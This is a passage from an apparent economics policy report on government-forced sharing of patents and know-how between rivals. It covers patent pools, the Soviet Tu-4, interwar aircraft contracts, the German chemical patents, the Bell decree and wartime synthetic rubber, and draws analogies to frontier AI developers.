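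Between competitors this can become a hold-up problem, in which one side commits money and the other then exploits its dependence. A recipient that has built a plant or rented data centres needs the teacher's help to use them, and the teacher can go slow or ask for more while appearing to cooperate. In the invented example above, the seller ends up $4 million better off by teaching well. A frontier developer ordered to teach a competitor would instead be strengthening that competitor, and its engineers could do what Collins's physicists did and answer only the questions put to them.

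### How much could somebody write down?

The economists Robin Cowan, Paul David and Dominique Foray made the best-known case against giving tacit knowledge so much weight in *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness* (2000). They argued that much of what people call tacit is knowledge nobody has found worth writing down at current costs. If writing it down becomes cheaper, or more people would use the result, more of it will be written down. They also warned that skilled groups who seem to work by instinct may have learned from manuals and shared definitions so thoroughly that they no longer consult them. An outsider who sees no manual in use may wrongly conclude that none could exist.

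Much of Collins's own evidence supports them. The length of a wire, the type of thread and the time spent pumping are easy to write down once somebody knows they matter. Collins describes how difficult procedures become routine as scientists come to understand them, and how a manufacturer may eventually build the whole procedure into equipment that a buyer can simply switch on. He also proposed that papers should report how many attempts a result took, so that others know when to persevere. Trying to copy a result can also reveal hidden knowledge. In *Replication after Collins*, Brenninkmeijer, Derksen and colleagues (2026) observed psychologists repeating earlier experiments and found that the work forced them to reflect on the role of skill and experience.

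A government can therefore get more disclosure than a first look at a company's files would suggest, if it pays experts to write and lets recipients come back with questions. But this argument is about what people could write down given enough money and time, and they may need a lot of both. If a policy has a deadline, knowledge that would take three years to write up is not much more available than knowledge that nobody can express. In a field that changes quickly, the document may also be out of date before the recipient has learned to use it.

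### The B-29

The Soviet copy of the American B-29 bomber shows what a recipient can do without a teacher. In 1944 three B-29s landed largely intact in the Soviet Far East after missions against Japan, and the Soviet Union kept them. Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to reproduce the aircraft. His engineers took one apart and measured its pieces, and used the others for test flights and reference. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories built about 850 of them.

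When Soviet engineers copied Boeing's B-29 from captured aircraft, they had no licence, no full set of production drawings and no help from Boeing. They had to work out a great deal that they couldn't learn from the aircraft. For example, American sheet metal came in thicknesses measured in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills rolled metric sheet, so the engineers had to decide for each part whether to use thicker or thinner metal. Large parts of Soviet industry also had to learn to make new materials and instruments.

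The Tu-4 shows that a complex technology can spread without its makers' cooperation. It is much weaker evidence of what an ordinary company could do with the same three aircraft. Tupolev had been designing large aeroplanes for two decades and had a dictator's authority over his suppliers. Soviet engine makers had built American engines under licence, with American help, in the 1930s. His engineers also copied a finished product, while its makers kept working on the next one. Boeing's B-47 jet bomber first flew in December 1947, seven months after the Tu-4.

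## Do patent pools raise or lower innovation?

Economic theory is fairly clear about how patent pools affect prices, but much less clear about how they affect invention. Sharing among companies that sell to the same customers can weaken the incentive to invent, because an invention that every competitor may use usually earns its inventor less. The Soviet copy of the B-29 gave Boeing no reason to put less work into its next bomber, because it took no orders from Boeing. But a pool can also help inventors by ending lawsuits and making licences cheaper.

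### What a pool does to prices

Suppose two firms each own one patent and can license it at no cost to themselves. Manufacturers' demand is Q = 1 − P, where P is the total royalty per unit and Q is the number of units they make, in millions. They make a million units if the royalty is zero and none if it is 1.

If the patents are complementary, a manufacturer needs both, so P is the sum of the two royalties, r₁ + r₂. The first owner earns r₁(1 − r₁ − r₂), which is highest when r₁ = (1 − r₂)/2. The second owner faces the same problem, so both charge 1/3, the only point at which neither would gain by changing its royalty. Manufacturers then pay 2/3 in total and make 1/3 of a million units, and each owner earns 1/9.

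A pool sets a single price, P, for both patents. It earns P(1 − P), which is highest at P = 1/2. Output rises to 1/2, and the owners split the income of 1/4 equally, so each gets 1/8. Manufacturers pay less and the owners earn more than when each owner sets its own price.

Separate owners charge too much because each ignores how its royalty affects the other's income. If one cut its royalty from 1/3 to 1/4, its own income would fall from 0.111 to 0.104, but the other's would rise from 0.111 to 0.139, so neither will cut its royalty alone. Economists call this horizontal double marginalisation, and *Patent pools, vertical integration, and downstream competition* gives it as the standard reason for letting a pool set the price of complementary patents.

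If the patents are substitutes, a manufacturer needs only one and licenses the cheaper one, so the owners undercut each other until the royalty is close to zero. A pool would end this competition and charge a royalty of 1/2.

| | Separate owners | Pool |
|---|---|---|
| Complementary patents | Royalty 2/3, output 1/3 | Royalty 1/2, output 1/2 |
| Substitute patents | Royalty near 0, output near 1 | Royalty 1/2, output 1/2 |

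The pool charges the same price in both cases, so a regulator can't tell from the price whether the pool is doing good or harm. *Efficient Patent Pools* (Lerner and Tirole, 2004) proposes testing this by letting every member also license its own patent outside the pool. If the patents are substitutes, a member can offer its own for 0.45, take all the customers and earn almost 0.25 instead of its 1/8 share. The other member will respond, and the pool's price will collapse. If the patents are complements, owners who priced them separately would charge a total of 2/3, so manufacturers would keep buying the package for 1/2. Separate licensing therefore undermines a pool that raises prices but has no effect on one that lowers them.

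The test is less reliable in practice because many patents are partly complements and partly substitutes, and pool members who deal with one another regularly may quietly agree not to undercut each other. The test also concerns prices rather than innovation. *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?* (Lampe and Moser 2012) points out that Lerner and Tirole's model includes no firms outside the pool and offers little insight into innovation.

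Cheaper licences should encourage some invention, because more manufacturers will then want improvements. But members may do less research if they can use one another's results. In 1956 the economist Floyd Vaughan complained that the 1917 aircraft pool "took away each member's incentive for basic inventions". We can't tell from theory which effect is larger.

### The sewing machine pool

The sewing machine pool of 1856 is a good case for the optimistic theory. It combined nine complementary patents and stopped its members suing one another. Before the pool, Elias Howe charged $25 a machine for his patent alone. The pool charged outsiders $15 for all nine patents and its members $5, and it later cut both fees.

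Innovation still seems to have slowed. In *Do Patent Pools Encourage Innovation?*, Lampe and Moser (2009) found that the pool's members obtained ten patents in 1855, then about three a year from 1857 to 1861 and two a year from 1866 to 1870. After the pool ended in 1877, their patents rose again, to nine in 1879. Outsiders' patents rose from 29 in 1856 to more than 100 in 1858, perhaps because small firms wanted protection against a powerful opponent, but fell to 21 by 1862. They rose again after the Civil War, fell in the pool's last years, and reached nearly 300 in 1882.

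Lampe and Moser also collected sewing speeds, in stitches per minute, from advertisements, company records and trade shows. Speeds improved more slowly while the pool existed, so the fall in patents was probably not just a change in what firms chose to patent.

The pool took in no new patents after 1856, so a duty to share later inventions can't explain the slowdown. Lampe and Moser point instead to lawsuits against outsiders. The pool brought 15 of the 55 sewing machine cases decided during its lifetime, and it kept a litigation fund of more than $10,000, which was more than most small manufacturers sold in a year. Outsiders also paid higher fees than the members they competed with.

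Some outsiders switched to a substitute technology. The pool's patents covered the lockstitch, and Merges (2015) explains that the next-best alternative, the chain stitch, was weaker and more likely to unravel. Patents on the chain stitch rose as those on the lockstitch fell. *Patent pools and innovation in substitute technologies* (Lampe and Moser, 2013) describes a substantial increase in innovation in this inferior technology. Part of the apparent loss was therefore effort diverted to something less useful.

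This is only one industry, and its history includes a civil war and the long slump of the 1870s. Lampe and Moser controlled for the size of the army, population and national income. But their main statistical test compares pool members with other sewing machine firms, which the pool also affected.

### Twenty industries in the 1930s

A larger study avoids some of these problems. During the Depression, the US government largely stopped enforcing antitrust law, and firms in many industries formed pools that it might otherwise have blocked. *Patent Pools, Competition, and Innovation* (Lampe and Moser, 2016) studied 20 of these industries and found that patenting fell by 14% for each additional patent in a pool.

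In a draft of the same article, Lampe and Moser (2013) describe how they reached this figure. They collected 75,396 US patent applications made between 1921 and 1948 and sorted them by subclass, the patent office's narrow category for an invention. The pools held patents in 433 subclasses. Lampe and Moser compared these with 828 subclasses that contained no pooled patents but that patent examiners had marked as related to the pooled inventions. For example, the pooled patent for the Phillips screw belonged to a subclass for threaded fasteners, and one comparison subclass covered machines for making them.

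They then compared the change in the two groups, so that a slump affecting both would cancel out. Applications in the average pool subclass fell from 2.54 per year before the pool to 2.40 afterwards, while in the comparison subclasses they rose from 2.70 to 2.94. After allowing for differences between years and subclasses, they estimated that each additional pooled patent reduced applications by 0.36 per year. The 14% is this reduction divided by the pool subclasses' average of 2.47.

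The 2012 version of the study reported a 16% fall. Like the 2013 figure, this is an effect per pooled patent (0.39 fewer applications a year against the same average), although the 2012 abstract reads as if it were the whole effect of creating a pool. The two figures differ because the main calculation in 2012, unlike the one in 2013, let pool subclasses follow their own trend over time. When Lampe and Moser added such trends in 2013 as a check, they got 0.39 again.

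The estimated decline in patent applications shrinks to about 12% without two subclasses that had unusually many pooled patents, one of them for aircraft instruments, and to about 9% in a model designed for count data. The decline started small and grew, averaging 9% over the first five years and 17% after that. Applications rose just before a pool formed, which suggests that firms hurried to patent in anticipation, but leaving out that year hardly changes the result. Firms outside the pools, which had never agreed to share anything, made about 97% of the applications and so accounted for most of the decline.

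Nearly all of the fall came from 38 subclasses in which a pool combined patents from two or more firms. Applications there dropped from 4.20 a year to 2.60, and Lampe and Moser estimate that the pools reduced them by 56%. Lampe and Moser found no statistically significant change in subclasses where one firm had owned all the pooled patents. This suggests that pools reduce innovation when they bring together firms that were competing to improve the same technology.

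That conclusion is plausible, but less certain than the 56% figure makes it seem. It depends on a small number of subclasses, and two patents in the same subclass may be complementary. The gap was also much narrower in the 2012 version, which found 0.44 fewer applications per pooled patent where several firms had owned the patents and 0.30 fewer where one firm had. The second figure could be due to chance, but it isn't close to zero.

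The sample probably also makes pools look worse than they usually are. Lampe and Moser needed lists of pooled patents, and for most of the 20 pools they found those lists in court records from later government lawsuits. Some of these pools had done far more than share patents. Five machine tool makers divided the American market among themselves by product. Bendix, which made aircraft instruments, agreed not to sell its carburettors in Europe if its European partners stayed out of North America. A pool of furniture slipcover makers filed its first lawsuit nine days after it formed. The study is therefore good evidence about unsupervised pools, but weaker evidence about a pool that a government designs and supervises.

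### Do patent counts measure innovation?

Patenting can fall even when firms invent as much as before. Many firms take out patents mainly to bargain with in lawsuits, and if a pool ends the lawsuits, they may file fewer such patents. Firms may also keep some inventions secret, and patent counts don't include those.

To address the first problem, Lampe and Moser gave more weight to patents that later patents cited often, since these tend to be more important. With this weighting, the fall per pooled patent was 11% rather than 14%. Some of the lost patents were probably trivial, but most of the decline remains.

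Colour film offers evidence on innovation that doesn't rely on patent counts. In the early 1930s Technicolor filmed in colour with a special camera that ran three strips of film at once. Both Technicolor and Kodak were working on a cheaper single-strip film that would work in an ordinary camera. They pooled their patents in 1934, and research on the cheaper film slowed. Court orders ended the arrangement in 1948 and 1950, and in 1950 Kodak introduced a single-strip film good enough for studios. The share of American films made in colour rose from 20% in 1950 to 58% in 1954.

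Other causes may have contributed, such as the war and the arrival of television, which gave studios a new reason to film in colour. In the agreement, Kodak also promised not to process the new film commercially in the wide format that studios used. That promise restrained competition far more directly than sharing patents did, and the companies kept it until 1945.

The number of film patents fell only slightly under this pool. Lampe and Moser estimate a drop of about 4.5% for each pooled patent, or 10.5% when patents are weighted by citations. Yet film is their best-documented case of a delayed technology, so patent counts can understate the harm as well as exaggerate it. Patent counts are even less reliable for AI, because a frontier developer could stop making discoveries, or make twice as many, and still file about the same number of patents.

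### Modern pools

American regulators allowed few pools between the 1940s and the 1990s. In 1995 they revised their guidelines to permit pools of complementary patents needed for a particular technology, and between 1997 and 1999 they approved pools for the MPEG video standard and for DVDs. The pricing example supports pools of this kind.

The evidence on how modern pools affect innovation is thin and mixed. Lampe and Moser cite qualitative work suggesting that innovation in compact discs increased after a pool formed. Other researchers found that innovation in optical disc drives fell about as much as it had in sewing machines. Another study, of a pool of patents for open-source software, found a modest increase in the number of firms entering the fields where IBM had contributed patents. A pool for a technical standard also forms around a technology that has already beaten its rivals, and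 patenting in such a field might slow even without the pool as engineers move on to a successor.

The Medicines Patent Pool has a different purpose, which is to let generic manufacturers make patented drugs for sale in developing countries. Unitaid, an international body that funds treatments for poorer countries, set it up in 2010. Drug companies voluntarily license patents to it, at first for HIV medicines. In *Licensing Life-Saving Drugs for Developing Countries*, the economists Alberto Galasso and Mark Schankerman found a large and immediate increase in licensing when a patent entered the pool, but a much smaller effect on which drugs manufacturers sold. In *Global Drug Diffusion and Innovation with the Medicines Patent Pool*, Lucy Xiaolu Wang found that generic drug supplies, clinical trials and product approvals all increased.

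This pool might avoid the losses of the 1930s for two reasons. The patent owners keep their exclusive sales in rich countries, where they make most of their money, so sharing costs them little. The recipients are experienced drug manufacturers, which can usually work out how to make a compound once they have permission. An AI pool could copy the first condition only if developers had a large market that the recipients agreed to stay out of.

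### Aircraft designs before and after 1926

None of these pools made a company hand its designs to a competitor, but the US military forced aircraft makers to do so after the First World War. This is the closest evidence in aviation on how forced design sharing affects innovation. *Spillover Effects of Intellectual Property Protection in the Interwar Aircraft Industry* (Hanlon and Jaworski, 2019) studies what happened when the practice stopped.

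After a scandal over wartime profits, Congress made the military buy aircraft by competitive bidding. A company that designed a new airframe (the aircraft without its engine) received a small fee. The military then invited other companies to bid for the production order. If one of them won, the designer had to give it a prototype and a set of designs. The 1917 pool already prevented the designer from using patents to stop this. Between 1920 and 1924 the military spent $22 million on aircraft, all but $3 million through such bidding.

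Companies often lost the orders for aircraft they had designed. Curtiss won the order for a bomber designed by the Glenn L. Martin Company, because Martin had included its development costs in its bid. Martin later won the order for a navy scout-bomber that Curtiss had lost $180,000 designing, by bidding $23,000 an aircraft against Curtiss's $32,000.

Martin, one of the country's most experienced manufacturers, had won the right to build the design. It complained that it had received no blueprints, but admitted that they would have been useless in its factory anyway. Its staff drew new ones and produced what was in effect a different aircraft, which performed worse than the original. This is only an anecdote, but it suggests that even a full set of plans might not have let one company reproduce another's work.

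A loophole in the Air Corps Act of 1926 let the military negotiate with a single company. From then until 1934, the air arm spent $38 million on negotiated contracts and $750,000 through competitive bidding. A company that produced the best design could now expect to build it. The patent pool remained in force throughout, so the change isolates the effect of sharing designs.

Hanlon and Jaworski measured innovation by how well aircraft performed, which avoids the problem with patent counts. They collected data on fighters and bombers from 1918 to 1935 and used Britain as a comparison because each country bought almost entirely from its own manufacturers. They measured airframes by top speed and wing loading (the aircraft's weight divided by its wing area), which rose as designs improved. They measured engines, whose makers had patent protection before and after 1926, by horsepower relative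 to weight, frontal area and cylinder volume.

| Measure | US annual change before 1926 | US annual change after 1926 | US trend minus British, before | US trend minus British, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wing loading | 1.3% | 7.4% | 0.4 | 2.5 |
| Top speed | −0.1% | 6.7% | −2.8 | 3.1 |
| Engine power for its weight | 3.9% | −1.0% | 2.7 | −4.8 |
| Engine power for its frontal area | 13.0% | 7.2% | 8.4 | 0.9 |
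| Engine power for its cylinder volume | 2.4% | 4.3% | 0.4 | −1.8 |

The figures are approximate, and the last two columns are in percentage points. American airframes barely improved before 1926 but improved quickly afterward. The comparison with Britain clearly supports this for speed, but the difference in wing loading could be due to chance. By contrast, engine power for weight had been rising and then began to fall, which is also clear in the comparison with Britain. The results for frontal area are weaker, and those for cylinder volume show no reliable change.

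The pricing example helps explain why better protection for airframes could hurt engines, because the military needed both. If airframes sell at cost and only the engine maker can set a price above cost, it charges 1/2 and earns 1/4. If the airframe designer can do the same, each charges 1/3 and the engine maker's income falls to 1/9. Hanlon and Jaworski's model gives the same result, though it is more complicated because the government bargains over both prices. A merger would remove the problem by setting one price for both parts. Within three years of the 1926 law, both major makers of military engines had merged with airframe companies.

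The slowdown has other possible explanations. Congress passed laws in 1925 and 1926 that helped to create commercial aviation, and Lindbergh's Atlantic flight in 1927 brought a rush of interest and investment. Hanlon and Jaworski answer that the military still bought more aircraft by value than civilians did, and much more advanced ones. This answer is reasonable for airframes but less convincing for engines, because American engine makers were turning to durable, cheap-to-maintain engines for airlines. Measures of power wouldn't capture those improvements, so part of the slowdown may reflect this change in goals.

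Hanlon and Jaworski couldn't find consistent data on prices or profits, so the study doesn't show whether the government got better value after 1926. But the military had come to think that competitive bidding was holding back progress. It had tried to make up for the lack of private designs by producing its own at an army airfield in Ohio and a navy factory in Philadelphia. It was disappointed with the results, possibly because its designers worked separately from the companies that built the aircraft.

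### What separates the good pools from the bad

Complementary patents are the best sign that a pool will lower prices, but they don't guarantee more innovation. The sewing machine pool contained only complementary patents and made licences cheaper, yet invention still slowed. The pool's treatment of outsiders seems to have mattered more than the kind of patents it held. A pool that licenses everyone on the same terms and doesn't fund lawsuits against newcomers should be safer for innovation, though nobody has tested this directly.

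The risk that a pool lowers innovation is greater when its members had been competing to improve the same technology, and greater still when they also agree on what each may research or sell. The evidence is much weaker on whether members should have to share future inventions, because 16 of the 20 pools in the 1930s required it, leaving too few without the rule for a useful comparison.

An AI pool would face this risk if it included training recipes. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete to build similar general models, and many of their methods are alternative ways of doing the same job. Pooling these methods might save each company from repeating the others' work, but it would weaken each one's incentive to find a better method first. Such a pool would be closer to those in the 38 subclasses in the 1930s where patenting fell most than to a pool for a video standard that needs everyone's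 patents.

The aircraft evidence also shows that payment matters. Before 1926 a designer received a fee that didn't cover its costs and then had to bid against companies that had spent nothing on the design. A government that gave one developer's recipe to another could try to avoid this by paying the full cost of development, including failed experiments. It would also have to persuade developers that it would pay again next time, since their research depends on what they expect to earn from the next model.

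## What followed when governments forced firms to license their patents?

A government can also open patents without forming a pool, by licensing one owner's patents to anyone who asks. Economists have closely studied two American cases, German chemical patents after the First World War and the Bell telephone company's patents in 1956. Licensees of the German patents received no instruction in using them, and Bell had to supply only some technical information. In both cases other companies went on to invent more, but in chemicals this took most of a decade.

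### German chemical patents

The Trading with the Enemy Act of October 1917 let American firms use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. A week before the Armistice, Congress amended the act to confiscate the patents outright. From 1919 to 1926 the Chemical Foundation licensed them to American companies, granting most of the licences by 1922. The licences cost less than the market rate, and several companies could license the same patent. American firms had a lot to gain, since German firms had received 70% of the US patents granted on synthetic organic compounds between 1900 and 1910.

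Moser and Voena (2012), in *Compulsory Licensing*, measured the effect on American invention. They sorted 128,953 US chemical patents from 1875 to 1939 into 7,248 subclasses. American firms had licensed enemy patents in 336 of them. Moser and Voena then compared how patenting changed in those subclasses with how it changed in the rest, as Lampe and Moser did in their study of pools. This comparison removes much of the influence of industry-wide changes such as tariffs and better scientific training.

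American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each subclass with a licence, an increase of nearly 25% on the average of 0.62. Moser and Voena's headline figure is 20%. The estimate fell to 16% when they left out subclasses that the patent office created later. When they used only primary subclasses, excluding those used for cross-references, it fell to 8% and could have been due to chance, though the number of licences still had a clear effect. French inventors, who couldn't use the licences, showed no similar increase.

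American firms chose which patents to license, and tended to choose them in fields where they were weak. Moser and Voena argue that their estimate is therefore probably too low, because these firms had the furthest to catch up. Their argument isn't decisive, since a field that starts far behind can also grow quickly. But before the war, patenting by American inventors had followed similar trends in both groups of subclasses.

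The increase came slowly. It was first measurable in patents granted in 1927 and reached its full size in those granted from 1931. The patent office took about three years to grant a patent, so inventors must have applied for the later patents around 1928 or 1929, six to nine years after most of the licences were issued. The increase lasted through the 1930s, when Americans patented over 40% more in the licensed subclasses than they otherwise would have.

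### Why American chemists needed so long

By late 1919 American dye companies were making only about a hundred more dyes than before the war. Du Pont's first batches of indigo came out green, and it succeeded only after long experimentation, even though it had more than patents to work from. In 1916 a British company, Levinstein, had agreed to share with Du Pont its secrets for making indigo, including what it had learned from a confiscated German plant in Britain. Hounshell and Smith, historians of Du Pont quoted by Moser and Voena, wrote that the company was trying to do in months what had taken the Germans six or seven decades.

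Some of the patents left out essential information. The German company BASF had patented the Haber-Bosch process, which makes ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and described the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail. But it avoided saying which catalysts it used or how it prepared them, and American firms took nearly a decade to replicate the process. In a 1923 court case, a chemist with degrees from Yale and Columbia tried to make a gout drug from a confiscated German patent and failed.

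The Winthrop Chemical Company acquired Bayer's American production machinery along with its patents, but still couldn't work out how to make the 63 drugs it was supposed to sell. The authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left at the plant knew how to run the equipment.

In the early 1920s Du Pont also hired chemists away from German dye makers to get practical knowledge missing from the patents. Moser and Voena's figures can't separate the effect of such hiring from that of the licences, so some of the apparent benefit of Du Pont's licences may have come from its new employees. The scientists who fled Germany after 1933 arrived too late to have started the rise in American patenting, though they may have helped to sustain it.

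Missing knowledge was only part of the reason for the delay. During the recession of 1920, Du Pont cut the payroll of its dye research team from 565 people to 217 in about six months, and the remaining chemists had to wash their own dishes. A company with steadier funding might have learned faster.

Companies seem to have learned mostly by making the products themselves. Each licence Du Pont held was associated with 0.051 more Du Pont patents a year in that subclass, compared with 0.014 for each licence held by another firm. Du Pont may have chosen licences in fields it already planned to research, so the comparison doesn't prove that the licences caused the difference. But it fits the industry's history, in which companies that worked on a German process gradually learned to improve it.

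### The Bell decree

In 1949 the US government sued to separate American Telephone & Telegraph (AT&T) from Western Electric, the subsidiary that made its equipment. AT&T was the parent of the Bell System, which provided most of the country's telephone service. The Defense Department lobbied against a break-up because it relied on Bell's research. In 1956 the government and AT&T settled through a consent decree, a court order whose terms both had accepted. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Jersey noted in *United States v. Western Elec. Co., Inc* (1981) that nobody had testified and the court had decided no issue of fact or law.

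The decree made Bell license all its existing patents free of charge to anyone who applied, except three large companies that already had cross-licences with it. It covered 7,820 patents, or 1.3% of all unexpired US patents. Bell could charge a reasonable royalty for later patents. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications, although 58% of its patents were mainly useful in other industries.

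*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2017) uses citations to measure how much other companies built on Bell's patents. A new patent has to cite the earlier ones it builds on, even if they are free to use. The paper compares 4,533 Bell patents with other companies' patents of the same age, in the same field and with the same number of earlier citations. From 1955 to 1960, the average Bell patent received about 0.135 citations a year from other companies, 17% more than the 0.115 expected without the decree. Across all the patents, that is roughly 1,000 extra citations.

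| Source of the citations | Change after the decree |
|---|---|
| All companies and inventors other than Bell | Up 17% |
| Young and small companies, and individual inventors | Up 32% |
| Larger or older companies | Up 6%, which could be chance |
| Four large companies already sharing patents with Bell | No measurable change |
| Foreign companies | No measurable change |
| Former Bell inventors and their collaborators | Down |

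Companies that already shared patents with Bell did not cite Bell's patents more, as they should have if those patents had simply been in fields that were about to take off. Several well-known researchers left Bell in these years, including William Shockley, one of the inventors of the transistor, but their departures can't explain the increase in citations. Citations by former Bell inventors fell, and the increase came from people with no connection to Bell.

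Watzinger and colleagues also found that patenting rose by about 25% in subclasses where Bell had patents, compared with similar ones where it had none. This is weaker evidence of the decree's effect, because the increase began in 1953, before anybody could have expected free licences. In the published version, Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2020) still describe a lasting increase, but only outside telecommunications.

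The free patent licences achieved least in telecommunications, where they made no measurable difference. The government had brought the case to open the market for telephone equipment, but Bell's operating companies ran most of the country's telephone service and bought their equipment from Western Electric, so a competitor with a better telephone had almost nobody to sell it to. Bell also barred customers from attaching equipment it hadn't supplied. According to History of Computer Communications, the Bell companies thought this rule covered even a plastic cover on the telephone book in a public booth.

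### The technical information in the decree

The Bell decree required the company to license its patents and also to provide "technical information relating to equipment" to people living in the United States, unless foreign interests controlled them. Westinghouse faced a similar duty under a 1953 decree from the same New Jersey court. The headnote to that decree, in *United States v. Westinghouse Electric & Manufacturing Company*, lists technical information alongside the patents that the company gave up.

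Foreign companies could use Bell's patents for free but had no right to this information, and they didn't cite the patents any more than before. This suggests that the information mattered, but the evidence is weak because foreign companies differed from American ones in many other ways. For example, those that patented in the United States may have been mostly large firms, and even large American firms gained little from the decree.

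The transistor better shows what explanation can add. Bell didn't want to look like a monopolist during the lawsuit, so it began licensing the transistor on standard terms in 1952. That April, more than 100 people from 40 companies attended a nine-day symposium on the technology, which included a visit to Western Electric's transistor factory. Thirty of the companies then took licences, each paying $25,000 in advance.

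In 1953, Bell's transistor patents began to receive more citations than comparable patents. Watzinger and colleagues estimate the increase at 52%, but warn that such an exceptional invention might have attracted more citations anyway. The increase didn't get much larger when the decree cut the royalty to zero in 1956, so the price seems to have mattered less than access on clear terms, with some teaching. The licences and the symposium came at almost the same time, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

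### When a licence is enough

Companies built on Bell's patents within about a year of learning that free licences were likely, whereas American chemists needed six to nine years to make full use of German patents. The recipients' skills probably explain much of the difference. American dye makers were entering a branch of chemistry that German firms had dominated for decades. Bell's patents covered many fields in which American engineers already worked, such as measuring instruments and audio equipment. A small company could also choose the one patent that was blocking its work.

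The completeness of the patents probably mattered too. A competent engineer may learn most of what they need from a drawing of an electrical device, but the outcome of a chemical process can depend on a catalyst that the patent doesn't name. This is a guess, since neither study measured how complete the patents were. It poses a problem for policy, because a company that expects the state to license its patents has a reason to leave out such details, as BASF did.

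An AI company with a licence but little experience might eventually learn to build large models, as Du Pont learned to make dyes. But the dyes Du Pont was trying to make were still worth making ten years later, which is unlikely to be true of a frontier model.

### Did the owners do less research?

Drug companies often argue that forced licensing discourages research. *Compulsory licensing and innovation* (Baten, Bianchi and Moser, 2017) weighs a patent owner's lower expected returns against the pressure from new competitors to invent more.

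The German firms seem to have invented more. *Does Compulsory Licensing Discourage Invention?*, an earlier version of the study by Baten, Bianchi and Moser, found that the American licences were associated with a 28% increase in invention in Germany. An even earlier draft, summarised by the Hoover Institution, gave 38%. That draft also found that firms whose patents had been licensed began to patent more in the affected fields, and that more firms did research in those fields. The rise in the number of firms fits the idea that new competition caused the increase in invention.

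German inventors also resumed patenting in the United States after it confiscated their property. In the subclasses with licences, Moser and Voena counted 103 US patents by German inventors in 1911, 2 in 1919 and 103 again in 1930. If the confiscation had persuaded German firms to rely on secrecy instead, the number should have stayed low after 1919.

Bell's research held up too. Its patenting didn't quite keep pace with that of other companies in its fields, and it built on its own earlier patents less often. But AT&T kept spending about 0.5% of its operating revenue on research, and the staff of Bell Labs grew from 6,000 to 12,000 between 1950 and 1960. The clearest change was that Bell shifted its research towards telecommunications, the only business it could still enter.

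Neither the German firms nor Bell lost much of the income that funded their research. The German firms lost their American patents but could still sell in Germany and elsewhere, and they could reasonably see the confiscation as a one-off act of war. Bell was a regulated monopoly whose customers covered its costs, and the licences mostly helped companies in markets Bell couldn't enter. Bell itself proposed compulsory licensing in 1954 to settle the case, and AT&T's shares rose relative to the market that spring. Watzinger and colleagues say it would be surprising if Bell's mild response were the norm.

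The objection is therefore much weaker against a single order covering existing patents than against a permanent duty to license. Under a permanent duty, a frontier developer would have to assume that its next invention would also go to its competitors. Neither the German firms nor Bell had to plan their research on that assumption.

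## When has know-how itself moved between rivals under government direction?

After 1919, American dye makers had the German patents, but nobody was obliged to teach them the processes. Governments have sometimes arranged the teaching as well, mostly during the Second World War and occasionally since, in antitrust cases and the COVID-19 pandemic. To compare these cases, we need to know what the companies shared, who did the teaching, what the teacher got for it, how capable the recipient already was, and how long the transfer took.

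The aircraft industry of the Second World War came closest to repeating the design clause of 1917. Boeing designed the B-17 bomber, but Douglas and Vega, a Lockheed subsidiary, built about 5,700 of the 12,700 produced. The three companies formed a joint committee in 1941, and Boeing shared drawings, tooling and staff with the other two. Both already built multi-engine aircraft, and they delivered their first B-17s about a year later. Ford, which took on Consolidated's B-24 bomber, knew far more about mass production than about aeroplanes. It sent engineers to Consolidated's San Diego factory early in 1941 and redrew the plans to suit its own methods, but completed only a few dozen bombers in 1942. By 1944 it was finishing about one an hour. The designers lost little by helping, because the government ordered more bombers than any one company could build.

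### Synthetic rubber

Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off 97% of the American supply of natural rubber, as Field (2023) explains in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*. The United States had to build a synthetic rubber industry quickly and with very little experience. The main product was Buna S, a tyre rubber made by joining the chemicals butadiene and styrene into long chains. The German company I.G. Farben had developed it, and Standard Oil of New Jersey held the American patent rights through a research partnership dating from the 1920s.

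I.G. Farben shared its know-how willingly while it hoped to make a sale. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), a study for the US Senate, describes how German experts came to America in 1938 and 1939 with test data, sample tyres and knowledge of compounding (mixing rubber with other ingredients). The partners separated when war broke out, and I.G. Farben assigned the jointly held patents to Standard for the United States and the British and French empires. In 1940 Standard was still disclosing all the details of its research on butyl, another synthetic rubber. But I.G. Farben, which by then answered to the Nazi government, refused to tell Standard anything about the equipment for joining the molecules of Buna. Standard therefore owned patents on a process that I.G. Farben would no longer explain, and the American government had no power to make it do so.

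The US government negotiated contracts for the patents it needed from American companies, though it could have seized the patents or forced the companies into a pool and let arbitrators set the royalties later. Time reported that the owners pooled their patents in December 1941, largely because of "nudges" from the Justice Department, which settled an antitrust case against Standard three months later. The contracts also covered technical information, because some of the necessary knowledge, such as the tyre companies' compounding formulas, was secret and unpatentable. According to the Polymer Science Learning Center, the agreement between Standard and the four big tyre companies was the first in which so many American companies agreed to share their trade secrets.

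| Product or step | What the government paid for the technology | How information moved |
|---|---|---|
| Buna S | Nothing, since the companies licensed one another free | Through a committee of Standard and the four largest tyre companies |
| Compounding | Nothing | Through a committee of the same four tyre companies |
| Butadiene and styrene | One-eighth of a cent per pound, which the companies divided among themselves | Mostly through a technical adviser, who decided what to pass on |
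| Butyl | Nothing during the war, then 3% to 5% of net sales | From Standard, for reasonable payment |

The government also paid for the plants, covered the companies' operating costs and added a fixed fee.

Solo found that the exchange worked well enough among the few large companies on the committees but failed the newcomers, which depended on the technical adviser. The same man held that post under every agreement, and he also arbitrated the patent disputes, directed a research institute in Pittsburgh part-time, and was the whole technical staff of the government agency in charge. A newcomer could request a particular set of data only if it already knew that another company held it, and it had to justify the request. Similarly, Collins's laser builders often didn't know what to ask.

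The butadiene and styrene agreements even gave companies a reason to avoid one another's methods. A company that made 100 million pounds of butadiene in a year would earn a royalty of $125,000, which it could keep in full unless it used a competitor's patented process, in which case the competitor could claim a share. A better process might lower the company's costs, but the government was paying those, so the company would gain nothing from the saving. It also couldn't earn a higher royalty by inventing something better, because the rate was fixed.

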